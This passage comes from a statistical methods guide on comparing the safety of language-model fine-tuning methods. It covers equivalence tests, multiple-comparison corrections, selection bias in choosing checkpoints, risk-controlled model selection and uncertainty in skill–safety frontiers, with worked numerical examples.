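A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. Before the experiment, the team fixes a margin, the largest increase in the harmful-response rate it would accept. It then tests the hypothesis that the new method is worse by at least that margin. The method passes if the upper end of the two-sided 90% confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin, which is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 5% level.

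In the invented example, method B's average rate is 1 point below method A's, and the 90% interval for the difference (B minus A) runs from −4.0 to 2.0 points. If the team had fixed a margin of 3 points, it could conclude that B is not meaningfully less safe than A on these prompts, but it could not conclude this with a margin of 1 point. The result doesn't show that B is safer under either margin, because the interval includes zero.

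A team must choose the margin before it sees the interval, because afterwards it can always find a margin that passes. The margin also determines how many runs the comparison needs. If two methods are truly equal and the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, an 80% chance of passing requires about 14 runs per method with a margin of 3 points and about 29 with a margin of 2.

An equivalence test goes further and requires the whole 90% interval to lie within the margin on both sides. It suits a claim that two methods are interchangeable, and with a 3-point margin it takes about 18 runs per method. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a study that compared two training methods for an image model. The two methods' scores differed by less than 0.006, against a margin of 0.01, but with two runs per method the chance of establishing equivalence was only about 3%.

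Three runs can be enough if the method is very stable. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) used three seeds per model design to show that two designs had equivalent prediction loss to within 0.01 (p = 0.003). Kaplan recommends reporting a bound with every finding of no change in a model's behaviour, so that readers know how large a change the test could have missed.

### Many comparisons

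A paper that compares its method with four others on five safety test sets makes 20 comparisons. If all the methods were equally safe and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 64%. Naming one main comparison before the experiment avoids most of this problem, but the other 19 still need a correction for multiple comparisons.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. For m comparisons, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose four comparisons give 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.045. The first is below its threshold of 0.0125, but the second is above its threshold of 0.0167, so only one difference is significant.

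The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest p-value that is no more than its rank times 0.05/m, and counts that one and all smaller ones as significant. In the same example, all four pass. Benjamini–Hochberg is reasonable for deciding which harm categories to investigate further. Holm's method is better when someone will act on each claim by itself.

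Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to a published table of nine models' scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant after correction. These gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points, and all three would have been significant without correction. The tests were unpaired because Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and paired tests might well have separated some of these models.

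The paper introduces a free Python library, also called evalci, that takes a table with one row per model and question. It calculates Wilson intervals, McNemar's test, permutation tests, both corrections and the number of questions needed for a given power. It can also resample whole groups of related questions, but it can't resample training runs and prompts together, so a team comparing methods needs to write the two-level bootstrap itself.

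Statistical correction does not help a team that searches for an effect and then tests it on the same data. In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven aspects of behaviour and found the clearest changes in two. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results from the new questions.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Few teams can afford to train each method 17 times. Fraser and colleagues accept that cost is a serious constraint, especially for large models, but argue that a paper claiming one model is safer than another, or one protection more effective, still needs some estimate of the uncertainty. They ask reviewers to consider whether single runs on five different models are worth more than five runs on one.

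Whether to do ten training runs on one model or spread them across five depends on the claim. Five runs of each method on one model show whether a difference on that model is real. One run of each method on each of five models gives five paired differences, whose spread includes both seed variation and differences between models. These can support a claim about the average effect across similar models, but they cannot show whether the method works on any particular one. To support a general claim, the team should analyse the five differences together rather than count each as a separate win.

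Given a fixed budget for one model, the variance formula shows how to divide it. Suppose a training run costs as much as generating and judging 5,000 responses, and the team can spend the equivalent of 55,000 responses on each method. With the example variances and one response per prompt, the options include:

| Runs per method | Prompts | Standard error of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50,000 | 4.2 points |
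| 2 | 22,500 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 1,875 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 500 | 1.6 |

Beyond about eight runs, the exact split between runs and prompts hardly matters. The single-run design is the worst by far, and with it the team also can't estimate the variation between runs. If training took much more resources relative to testing, the best design would have fewer runs and more prompts, but a comparison of methods would still need more than one run of each.

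To support a claim about a pretraining recipe, researchers should spend their budget on more base models before more post-training seeds. In Chang and colleagues' data, three base models with one post-training seed each gave a standard error of 2.0 points for a recipe's average failure rate. By their formula, 12 base models with one seed each would reduce it to 1 point. With fewer than eight base models, no number of post-training seeds would reduce it that far.

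Most fine-tuning teams have one base model and many settings, and they can save compute by repeating only some of their runs. A team that plans its main comparison in advance can use most of its runs on those two methods in the chosen setting, and describe single runs elsewhere as exploratory. If it can run each method only once, it can still make a well-supported claim about the two resulting checkpoints.

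## Choosing checkpoints and settings without flattering the result

To compare two methods, a team has to choose the settings and checkpoints that will represent each one. Usually it trains several versions, scores them all and reports the best score. That score is probably too good, because a version is more likely to score best if chance errors worked in its favor. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

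### Twenty checkpoints with the same true rate

Suppose a method produces 20 checkpoints that all have a true harmful-response rate of 6%, and the team scores each on 440 prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had 20 checkpoints for each method, model and dataset, from four LoRA settings and five epochs, and they reported the same scores they used to choose among them.

Each score has a standard error of 1.13 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors, or 2.1 points, below the true rate. The lowest score therefore averages about 3.9%, even though the checkpoints are all equally safe.

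| Checkpoints tried | Average distance of the lowest score below the true rate, in standard errors | Average lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 6.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.9% |

An ordinary confidence interval does not fix this, because it assumes the team chose the checkpoint before seeing the scores. A 95% Wilson interval around the lowest of the 20 scores would miss the true rate about 30% of the time.

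If the checkpoints truly differ, part of the winner's lead is real. A formula from Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, covers this case. If the true rates have a standard deviation of s and the independent errors a standard deviation of e, the best score is too good by an average of

κe²/√(s² + e²)

where κ is the number in the middle column of the table. If s and e are both 1.13 points, the lowest of 20 scores averages 3.0%, and the checkpoint that achieved it has an average true rate of 4.5%. Choosing the lowest score did find a safer checkpoint, but only half of the apparent improvement is real. The bias is worst when the candidates are nearly tied and the test is small, as the simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026) also found.

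Hu and Tang measured the bias in a system that repeatedly rewrites a language model's instructions and keeps any version that scores better. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on new questions, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points higher. The system reused the same questions for many rounds, so a single choice among 20 checkpoints should cause less bias.

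### Why shared prompts reduce the bias

The 3.9% figure is too pessimistic for most real comparisons, because all the checkpoints answer the same prompts. If the prompts are easy, every score falls together and the ranking stays the same. Only errors that differ between checkpoints can change which one looks best. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r).

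For example, if two checkpoints each fail 26 of the 440 prompts and share 21 of those failures, their correlation is about 0.8. The lowest failure rate among 20 such checkpoints averages 5.1%. With only 14 shared failures, the correlation is about 0.5 and the average is 4.5%. Random sampling of responses lowers the correlation because each checkpoint's responses are sampled independently. The shared error is as likely to raise the reported rate as to lower it.

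In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) proved that similarity between models limits this kind of overfitting to a test set. In their data, pairs of image classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. They also found high similarity among models from large searches over training settings, which are closer to what a fine-tuning team does.

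The reduction can be large. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied their own program, which searches for a good model for tabular data and had been choosing the winner by its test score. This inflated the reported accuracy by an average of 0.27 points, about a fifth of the 1.30 points they had calculated for independent errors. Shared data explain only part of the difference. Even when errors are independent, their formula overstates the bias for a few dozen candidates by about a quarter. They also measured the 0.27 points against a model chosen on separate data, which was already better than the average candidate.

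### Unequal tuning and inflated frontiers

Selection bias favours the method that the team tried at more settings. Suppose methods A and B are equally safe, and the team scores 5 checkpoints of A and 20 of B. If the errors are independent, the lowest score averages 4.7% for A and 3.9% for B. B has the lowest score overall 80% of the time, because it has 20 of the 25 checkpoints. Researchers give their own method this advantage when they tune it carefully and run its rivals at default settings.

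Unequal effort can also produce real differences that don't reflect the quality of the methods. Zhang and Zhao's program first appeared to beat two established rivals, scoring best on 59.4% of datasets. They then stopped it from choosing on test data, reduced how far it overran its time limit and gave every program an equal share of the computer. After these changes, it scored best on 34.3% of datasets, and its lead over either rival was no longer significant. The change in selection accounted for about 5 percentage points of the fall, and they attribute most of the rest to unequal computing time.

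The checkpoints on a frontier are selected for both skill and safety, so chance pushes the frontier outward on both axes. Suppose the 20 checkpoints with a true harmful-response rate of 6% also have the same true skill of 70%, measured on 500 questions. With independent errors, the highest skill score averages 73.8%. On average, 3.6 of the 20 points are on the frontier, which runs from one with about 3.9% harmful responses to one with about 73.8% skill. Because all 20 checkpoints are equally good, the apparent trade-off between skill and safety is due to chance.

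Automatic searches have the same problem. *KNN-Averaging for Noisy Multi-objective Optimisation* (2021) reports that these searches typically find solutions near the true frontier but overestimate their quality. Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, adds that someone choosing a point from a noisy frontier may also choose the wrong one, so an evaluation should include the loss from that mistake.

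### Separate prompts for choosing and reporting

The most dependable remedy is to score the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts. This is necessary even though nobody trains on the prompts. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes this point about choosing instructions for a model: the bias comes from the choice itself. A team can proceed as follows:

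1. Before scoring anything, divide the safety prompts into a selection set and a reporting set. Keep different wordings of the same request together.
2. Give each method the same number of settings, seeds and saved checkpoints.
3. Write down the selection rule, including how to break ties. One possible rule is to take the highest skill score among checkpoints with a harmful-response rate below 10%.
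4. Score every checkpoint on the selection set and apply the rule.
5. Score only the chosen checkpoints on the reporting set, and publish those scores even if they are disappointing.

If the team switches to another checkpoint after seeing the reporting scores, it has selected again and needs new prompts. If it selects a frontier, it should likewise rescore all the chosen points on new prompts and keep them in the plot, including any that the new scores show to be dominated. The difference between the old and new scores estimates how much selection made the frontier look better than it is, and *Dual-stage optimizer for systematic overestimation adjustment applied to multi-objective genetic algorithms* (2023) proposes ways to summarise this difference in one number. If skill affects the choice, the team also needs separate sets of skill questions for selection and reporting.

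Reporting on 220 of 440 prompts, instead of all of them, raises the standard error of a 6% harmful-response rate from 1.1 to 1.6 points, and choosing on the other 220 makes a poor choice more likely. A very small reporting set is little use for measuring safety. Hu and Tang found that 64 new questions removed the average bias from their results, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A harmful-response rate of 6% measured on 64 prompts has a standard error of 3 points.

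Researchers can avoid this drawback by choosing a checkpoint on one public test set, such as BeaverTails, and reporting results on another, such as SORRY-Bench. All 440 SORRY-Bench prompts are then available for the final score, although the best checkpoint on one set may not be the best on the other.

Another option is to split the prompts in half many times, choose on one half and score on the other each time, and average the results. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this, with confidence intervals, for choosing a model's instructions. When the same data were used to choose the winner and to score it, the reported score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value. That gap probably overstates the selection bias, because the reference gives nearly equal weight to every candidate, and the winner may truly be better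 than average. Choosing on one half and scoring on the other gave results 0.7 to 0.9 points below the top score, which is a better estimate of the bias.

Repeatedly splitting the prompts in half uses them more fully, but the selected checkpoint may differ from one split to the next. The average score across splits therefore describes the selection procedure, which suits a claim about a method. A developer who wants to release one checkpoint still needs a score for that checkpoint.

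Tuning both methods equally requires no extra prompts, but it takes more training runs for the rival method or fewer for the new one. Equal tuning is still necessary when results are reported on a separate set of prompts, because a longer search also finds settings that are truly better. The only drawback of fixing the selection rule in advance is lost flexibility. Without a fixed rule, the team can try several and keep the one that makes its method look best.

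Formulas can also correct the winning score without new data. *Valuing Winners* found that strong corrections could overshoot when candidates were nearly tied, and that the uncorrected score was often more accurate when one candidate was clearly best. A team that tests the winner on new prompts does not have to guess which case applies.

### Choosing on skill alone

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose training settings by skill, because developers who fine-tune a model usually do. If safety scores play no part in the choice, errors in those scores can't influence it, so the team can report the harmful-response rate on all 440 prompts without selection bias. The winning skill score is still biased upward, but skill tests often have enough questions to use some for choosing settings and the rest for reporting.

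The drawback is that small differences in skill can decide the safety result. In the invented example from the first section, A3 scored 70% on skill and A4 scored 69%, a gap that chance could easily produce with 500 questions. With a slightly different set of questions, A4 could have scored higher and been selected, and method A's harmful-response rate would have been 25% instead of 18%.

Choosing on skill alone can also miss a better trade-off. It selects A3 for method A and B4 for method B, with harmful-response rates of 18% and 20%, so A looks safer. But B3 has the same skill as A3 and a harmful-response rate of 12%. Skill-only selection shows what happens when developers ignore safety during tuning. A developer who would accept B3's 3-point loss of skill relative to B4 for an 8-point lower harmful-response rate needs to see the frontier between skill and safety.

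### Selecting settings with a statistical guarantee

Sometimes a developer mainly needs assurance that the chosen model is below a safety limit. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) explains how to choose among many candidates while controlling the risk of approving an unsafe one. It also describes Pareto testing, a method for choices that involve several goals, which *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) introduced.

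Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints and wants a harmful-response rate of at most 10%, with at most a 5% risk of approving any checkpoint above that limit. It splits its 440 prompts in half.

It uses the first half to score all 20 checkpoints, keep those on the skill–safety frontier, and order them from strongest to weakest evidence that they are below the limit. With one safety limit, this means from the lowest harmful-response rate to the highest. Suppose four checkpoints remain, with skill scores of 64%, 67%, 70% and 72%.

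The team then tests the checkpoints in that order on the second half of the prompts. If a checkpoint's true rate were 10%, the chance of 14 or fewer harmful responses to 220 prompts would be about 4%, and the chance of 15 or fewer about 7%. A checkpoint therefore passes with 14 or fewer. The team stops at the first failure. If the four checkpoints give 9, 12, 16 and 13 harmful responses, the team approves the first two, which have 64% and 67% skill. It can't approve the fourth, even though 13 is low enough to pass, because the third failed.

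Because the order is fixed, the team can test every checkpoint at the 5% level without the usual correction for multiple comparisons. The team can approve an unsafe checkpoint only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance. All the approved checkpoints are therefore below the limit with at least 95% probability, and the team can choose the most skilled of them. This does not guarantee that the chosen checkpoint is the best one available.

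The guarantee holds only if the prompts are drawn independently from the kind of requests the model will face and the two halves do not overlap. Public test sets are not random samples of users' requests, and prompts in the same category may fail together, which would make this test too lenient. The limit also applies to what the judge labels harmful, so the judge's errors have to be handled separately.

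With few prompts, the method will reject many safe models. A checkpoint with a true rate of 6% has about a 66% chance of passing on 220 prompts, compared with 92% if the team had chosen it beforehand and tested it on all 440. Testing candidates in a poor order can make this worse, because one early failure blocks every later candidate. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) criticises Pareto testing for putting search effort into parts of the frontier far from the limit, and directs the search towards the relevant region instead.

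Repeating the procedure for several limits produces a frontier of approved settings, but the 5% risk then applies to each limit separately. Farzaneh and Simeone consider settings that developers can change without retraining, such as temperature. The same calculation works for a fixed list of finished checkpoints, but retraining with an approved checkpoint's settings produces a new model that the guarantee does not cover.

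### The best seed and the best setting

*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) argues that a seed is a training setting like any other, and counts choosing the best one on separate validation data as a safe practice. This is reasonable for a developer who wants one good model. If the true safety of training runs varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, the safest of five runs is about 3.5 points safer than the average run, and the developer can release that model.

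But another team can't use the lucky seed. A good learning rate often works well on similar data, whereas the same seed with different data gives a different order of examples and a new random result. In the five-seed example, method B's harmful-response rate was 11% in its best run and 14% on average. Comparing that best run with method A's average of 15% would turn a 1-point gap into a 4-point gap. Testing the best run on new prompts would not correct this, because that run may really be that safe. If "train five models and keep the safest" is part of method B, method A should also get five attempts, and the reported training compute should include all five runs.

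Lucky seeds can also distort the choice of settings. Suppose a team trains one model at each of four equally safe settings, with the same variation between runs. Even with unlimited prompts, the best-scoring setting will look about 3 points safer than it is, on average. The team can remove this error by retraining the chosen setting with new seeds and reporting only the new runs. Saving more checkpoints from the original runs does not help, because checkpoints from one run share the same seed.

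## Drawing and comparing whole frontiers with their uncertainty

A skill–safety plot usually shows each model as a dot, sometimes with a horizontal error bar for skill and a vertical one for the harmful-response rate. Even a team that chose its checkpoints fairly has to estimate how far noise could shift the dots and whether one method's frontier really lies beyond another's.

### From two error bars to a joint region

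If each bar is a 95% interval and the two errors are independent, the rectangle that the bars span covers both true values only 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). With 97.5% intervals, which extend 2.24 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, it covers both at least 95% of the time, whether or not the errors are independent.

An ellipse can use the relationship between the errors. Let u and v be the distances of a candidate pair of true values from the measured skill and harmful-response rate, in standard errors, and let ρ be the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% region contains every pair for which:

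(u² − 2ρuv + v²)/(1 − ρ²) ≤ 5.99

For a single checkpoint, ρ is close to zero because the skill and safety tests use different prompts. The ellipse is then upright and extends 2.45 standard errors each way. Across seeds, as mentioned earlier, the two scores may vary together. Suppose the five runs of method B at setting 3 had these skill scores:

| Seed | Skill score | Harmful-response rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
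| 1 | 70% | 12% |
| 2 | 72% | 16% |
| 3 | 72% | 14% |
| 4 | 71% | 17% |
| 5 | 70% | 11% |

The correlation between skill and harmful responses is 0.69, so the more skilled models tended to be less safe, and the ellipse is tilted. The formula gives 4.3 for a candidate 1.9 standard errors above the average on both scores, which places it inside the ellipse. For a candidate 1.9 standard errors above the average in skill and 1.9 below it in harmful responses, the formula gives 23. That candidate is far outside the ellipse, although the two separate error bars include it.

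That calculation needs many runs. With five, the standard errors and the correlation are so uncertain that the limit rises from 5.99 to 25.5, and even the second candidate falls just inside it. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.98, so the true tilt could be in the opposite direction. With so few runs, it is better to plot each run as a dot and draw widened bars around the average. Here the bars extend 1.6 points each way for skill and 4.0 points each way for the harmful-response rate.

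### Resampling prompts and redrawing the frontier

A frontier has an extra kind of uncertainty because small changes in the scores can change which models belong to it. Zeng and colleagues measured this in their study of methods that shorten a model's written reasoning. They plotted several measures of trustworthiness against the average length of the output, where shorter is better. These are their results for Qwen3-8B on the 400 harmful prompts of HarmBench:

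| Version | Responses judged safe | Average length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 68.8% | 682 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 500 |
| DPO | 65.0% | 648 |
| BeConcise | 63.0% | 880 |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 553 |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 505 |

The frontier consists of the original model and TokenSkip, which dominates the other four versions. To see how much this depended on the prompts, Zeng and colleagues sampled 400 prompts with replacement, used the same sample for every version, recalculated both scores and redrew the frontier. They did this 10,000 times.

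Only 30.8% of the resamples gave exactly the same frontier. Across all resamples, the original model stayed on the frontier in 91.2% and TokenSkip in 99.8%. At most 9% of resamples therefore lost either of them, so a new version must have joined in at least 60%. Zeng and colleagues understate this when they say that nearby versions occasionally joined the frontier.

Two near ties probably explain most of the changes. DPO gave one fewer safe response than TokenSkip, so it joins the frontier whenever a resample reverses that difference. L1-Max's output was five tokens longer than TokenSkip's, and L1-Max joins whenever its output comes out shorter, even though it was 7 points less safe. On FaithEval, which tests whether a model reports when a text does not answer a question, the resamples recovered the exact frontier 95.3% of the time. The output of both versions on that frontier was shorter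 and more truthful than that of any version off it.

This method needs no new training or testing, and it works well for claims about which finished models are on the frontier. It assumes that the prompts are an independent sample. It doesn't capture how results would vary with retraining unless the team also resamples runs, as in the two-level bootstrap described earlier.

An inclusion rate of 91% does not mean that the model has a 91% chance of being on the true frontier, because the resamples vary around the observed scores, which already make the frontier look too good. The rate also depends on the other models in the plot. If someone adds a near copy of a frontier model, the two will often displace each other from the frontier in the resamples, and both will look unstable.

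### Intervals at a fixed skill level

Developers often want to know which method is safer at a given minimum skill. Comparing methods rather than individual checkpoints requires several frontiers per method. Suppose the team trains a model at each of the four settings with each of five seeds, for a total of 20 runs per method. The four runs that share a seed form a sweep. For each sweep, the table gives the lowest harmful-response rate among models with at least the stated skill.

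| Sweep | A, 60% skill | A, 70% skill | A, 73% skill | B, 60% skill | B, 70% skill | B, 73% skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% | 18% | none | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| 2 | 6% | 12% | none | 9% | 16% | 22% |
| 3 | 7% | 15% | 21% | 10% | 14% | 19% |
| 4 | 7% | 13% | none | 11% | 17% | 22% |
| 5 | 9% | 17% | none | 9% | 11% | 18% |
| Median | 7% | 15% | none | 9% | 14% | 20% |

Each point on the frontier comes from a model that the team trained. In *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers*, Fonseca and Fleming (1996) warn against joining frontier points with a smooth curve, because the true trade-off may not be smooth and no known model gives the results in between.

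At 60% skill, method B's average rate is 2.0 points higher than A's, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 3.7 points from a t-test on the sweeps. At 70% it is 1 point lower, with an interval from 4.7 points lower to 2.7 points higher. At 73% the team can't calculate an average for A, because only one of its five sweeps produced a model with that much skill. Leaving out the other four would compare all of B's sweeps with A's luckiest one.

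The skill cut-off adds noise too. With 500 task questions, a skill score near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, and a model whose true skill is exactly at a 70% cut-off will miss it about half the time.

### Why a row of intervals is not a band

Each of these intervals has a 95% chance of covering the true gap at its own skill level. For three independent levels, the chance that all three intervals cover their true gaps falls to 86%. Neighbouring levels often share models, so their errors are correlated and the real chance is between 86% and 95%.

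The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of skill levels planned for comparison. With three levels, each interval becomes a 98.3% interval, and the one at 60% skill widens to run from −0.2 to 4.2 points. The evidence that A is safer at that level was only just significant before the correction and is no longer significant.

With many levels, this correction is too strict, and a bootstrap can account for the correlation between them. In each resample, the team calculates how far the gap at every level has moved from its original value, in standard errors, and records the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these values then replaces 1.96 at every level. It would be 2.39 for three independent levels and 1.96 for levels that always move together. But with only five sweeps, the bootstrap underestimates the variation, and the simpler correction with a t multiplier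 is safer.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three strategies for cutting a model's reasoning short and plotted the best accuracy each could reach with a given token budget. To draw 95% intervals at 101 budgets, they resampled the questions and the model's attempts 10,000 times and solved for the best choices again each time. They state that the shaded region shows a separate interval for each budget, not a band that covers the whole curve.

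The three strategies' frontiers can't cross, because the most flexible strategy allows every decision that the second does, and the second allows every decision that the least flexible one does. Guan and colleagues therefore know the order of the three without statistics and need the intervals only for the sizes of the gaps. Two fine-tuning methods have no such relationship, so their order can change from one skill level to the next.

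### Hypervolume

Hypervolume reduces a frontier to one number. With two axes it is the area of all the results that the frontier dominates, up to a reference point that marks the worst result worth counting. Take a reference point of 50% skill and 30% harmful responses, and the four plotted points of method B from the first section. The area divides into strips:

| Skill range | Lowest harmful-response rate | Width × height | Area |
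| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% to 58% | 5% | 8 × 25 | 200 |
| 58% to 65% | 8% | 7 × 22 | 154 |
| 65% to 70% | 12% | 5 × 18 | 90 |
| 70% to 73% | 20% | 3 × 10 | 30 |

The total area is 474 for method B and 370 for method A. B's frontier is at least as good as A's everywhere, so B has the larger area for any reasonable reference point.

The area depends partly on the number of settings. If the team had trained B only at settings 1 and 3, its area would have been 416 instead of 474, although the method is the same. Adding a setting can increase the area but never reduce it, so hypervolume favors the method that the researchers tried most often. Noise adds to this advantage by pushing the frontier outward.

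When frontiers cross, the choice of reference point can decide the winner. The median rates from the five sweeps cross, with A safer at 60% skill and B better at 70% and 73%. The table gives the area under each method's medians for several reference points:

| Reference point | Area for A | Area for B | Larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% skill, 30% harmful | 380 | 400 | B |
| 30% skill, 30% harmful | 840 | 820 | A |
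| 50% skill, 22% harmful | 220 | 216 | A |
| 0% skill, 100% harmful | 6,430 | 6,560 | B |
| 50% skill, 30% harmful, logarithm of the rate | 21.5 | 20.9 | A |

A reference point with less skill gives more weight to the low-skill end of the frontier, where A is better. A reference point with a lower harmful-response rate gives less weight to B's most skilled models, which are also its least safe. B's lead is only 2% when the reference point is the worst possible scores, because the two methods' areas overlap almost entirely.

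Watanabe (2023), in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, points out that stretching an axis evenly multiplies every area by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. This holds as long as the reference point stretches with the axis. Rescaling scores so that the worst observed result becomes zero, and measuring from there, moves the reference point whenever a model with a worse result is added. Taking logarithms can also change the ranking, because a fall from 10% to 5% then counts as much as one from 20% to 10%.

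Watanabe also shows that a method can gain a large area by improving only one score. In his example, one score varies between 0 and 1 and the other only between 0 and 0.00001. Reaching the best 1% on the first can multiply the area by 10.9, while doing so on the second barely changes it. He recommends choosing a reference point close to the actual results.

Hypervolume makes the statistics easy. Each sweep gives one number, and a sweep that never reaches 73% skill gets no area there, so no values are missing. Calculated from the three skill levels in the sweep table, with the reference point at 50% skill and 30% harmful responses, the average area is 381 for A and 395 for B. The difference of 14 has a 95% interval from −42 to 70. But A did better at one end and B at the other, which these averages don't show. López-Ibáñez, Stützle and Paquete (2010), in *Graphical Tools for the Analysis of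 Bi-objective Optimization Algorithms*, object to single-number measures for this reason, and add that different measures can lead to different conclusions.

### The attainment function

The alternative that López-Ibáñez and colleagues recommend keeps the whole plot. Pick a target, such as at least 70% skill with at most 15% harmful responses. A sweep reaches the target if at least one of its models is that good on both scores. The empirical attainment function gives, for every possible target, the share of sweeps that reach it:

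α(target) = number of sweeps that reach the target / number of sweeps

The median attainment surface is the boundary of the targets that at least half of the sweeps reach, which means at least three when there are five sweeps. At the skill levels in the table, it passes through the median rates, which for B are 9%, 14% and 20%. The best surface bounds the targets that at least one sweep reaches, and the worst surface bounds those that all of them reach. Like the worst run, these two surfaces depend on how many sweeps the team trained.

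Watanabe's free software draws the median surface with a shaded band between the quartiles. The band shows how much the sweeps vary, but it is not a confidence interval for the median. With five sweeps, the range from the second-best to the fourth-best result at a given skill level covers the true median only 62.5% of the time. The range from best to worst covers it 94% of the time, missing only when all five sweeps fall on the same side.

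The median surface can also give too favourable a picture of a single sweep. Three of B's five sweeps reach its median rate at 60% skill and three reach its median rate at 70%, but only two reach both. For A, the same three sweeps reach both medians. This difference matters to a developer who plans to train one sweep and choose from it later. Fonseca and Grunert da Fonseca, in *The Attainment-Function Approach to Stochastic Multiobjective Optimiser Assessment and Comparison*, use a second-order attainment function to measure the share of runs that reach two targets together.

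### Testing one target and testing all of them

For a target fixed in advance, the comparison comes down to two counts, and Fisher's exact test gives the p-value. In the example:

| Target | Sweeps of A | Sweeps of B | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% skill, at most 9% harmful | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.44 |
| 70% skill, at most 15% harmful | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.00 |
| 73% skill, at most 22% harmful | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.048 |

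Six of the ten sweeps reach the third target. If the methods were equally good, each of the 210 ways to pick six sweeps from ten would be equally likely. Five of them include all of B's sweeps and one of A's, and another five include all of A's and one of B's. The p-value is therefore 10/210, or 0.048.

Counts need many sweeps because they leave out how far each sweep was from the target. At 60% skill, the t-test gave an interval that excluded zero, while comparing the counts, 5 of 5 against 3 of 5, gives a p-value of 0.44. If the shares stayed the same, the p-value would be 0.087 with ten sweeps per method and 0.017 with 15. The count has an advantage at 73% skill, where four of A's sweeps have no rate to average.

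The p-value of 0.048 holds only if the team named that target before it saw the results. To search over all targets, Fonseca and Grunert da Fonseca take the largest gap between the two attainment functions anywhere on the plot. The procedure is:

1. Find the largest difference between the methods in the share of sweeps that reach a target.
2. Shuffle the method labels among the sweeps, keeping each sweep whole, and find the largest difference again.
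3. Repeat for every possible split, or for several thousand random ones.
4. The p-value is the share of splits with a difference at least as large as the real one.

*Demonstrating the Feasibility of Automatic Game Balancing* (Volz, Rudolph and Naujoks, 2016) describes this as similar to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of a single score by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The test assumes that the sweeps are independent and that, if the methods are the same, any sweep could equally well have come from either method.

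In the example, the largest gap at the three skill levels is 0.8, at the target of 73% skill and 22% harmful responses. Of the 252 ways to divide ten sweeps into two groups of five, 38 produce a gap at least this large, so the p-value is 0.15, about three times the value for the single target. With five sweeps per method and no tied scores, a gap of 0.8 can never be significant at the 5% level, because even for a single score, 20 of the 252 splits produce a gap that large, which gives a p-value of 0.079. To get a significant result, the team would need a target that every sweep of one method reaches and no sweep of the other does.

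A search over targets can also mislead with larger samples. Fonseca and Fleming compared two search algorithms on a design problem, with 21 runs of each. They tested the median surfaces point by point at the 5% level and found one algorithm better at both ends of the frontier and the other better in the middle. At the 1% level, the difference in the middle was not significant. Fonseca and Grunert da Fonseca later tested the same two algorithms over the whole frontier, again with 21 runs of each. The largest gap was 0.571, with a p-value of 0.091, which is not significant at the 5% level.

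In their second-order test on this pair, the largest gap was 0.762, with a p-value of 0.016. The algorithms therefore differed in how often they reached pairs of targets in the same run, even though the evidence for a difference at single targets was weak.

### What the theory of fairness–accuracy frontiers proves

Economists have developed a more formal theory for a related problem. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) studies algorithms that make decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Each algorithm has an average error for each of two groups. One algorithm beats another if neither group's error is higher, the gap between the groups is no wider, and at least one of these three quantities is strictly smaller. The frontier is the set of error pairs that no possible algorithm beats.

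Their method depends on the set of achievable error pairs being convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. How far a convex set extends in each direction determines its shape completely. For a direction q, which assigns a weight to each group's error, the support function is:

h(q) = the largest value of q₁ × error₁ + q₂ × error₂ over all achievable pairs

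Liu and Molinari estimate this function from a sample of n people. They prove that the estimation error, multiplied by √n, approaches a Gaussian process, a random function whose values are jointly normal, for all directions together. The theory therefore describes how errors in different parts of the frontier are related, which separate intervals don't show.

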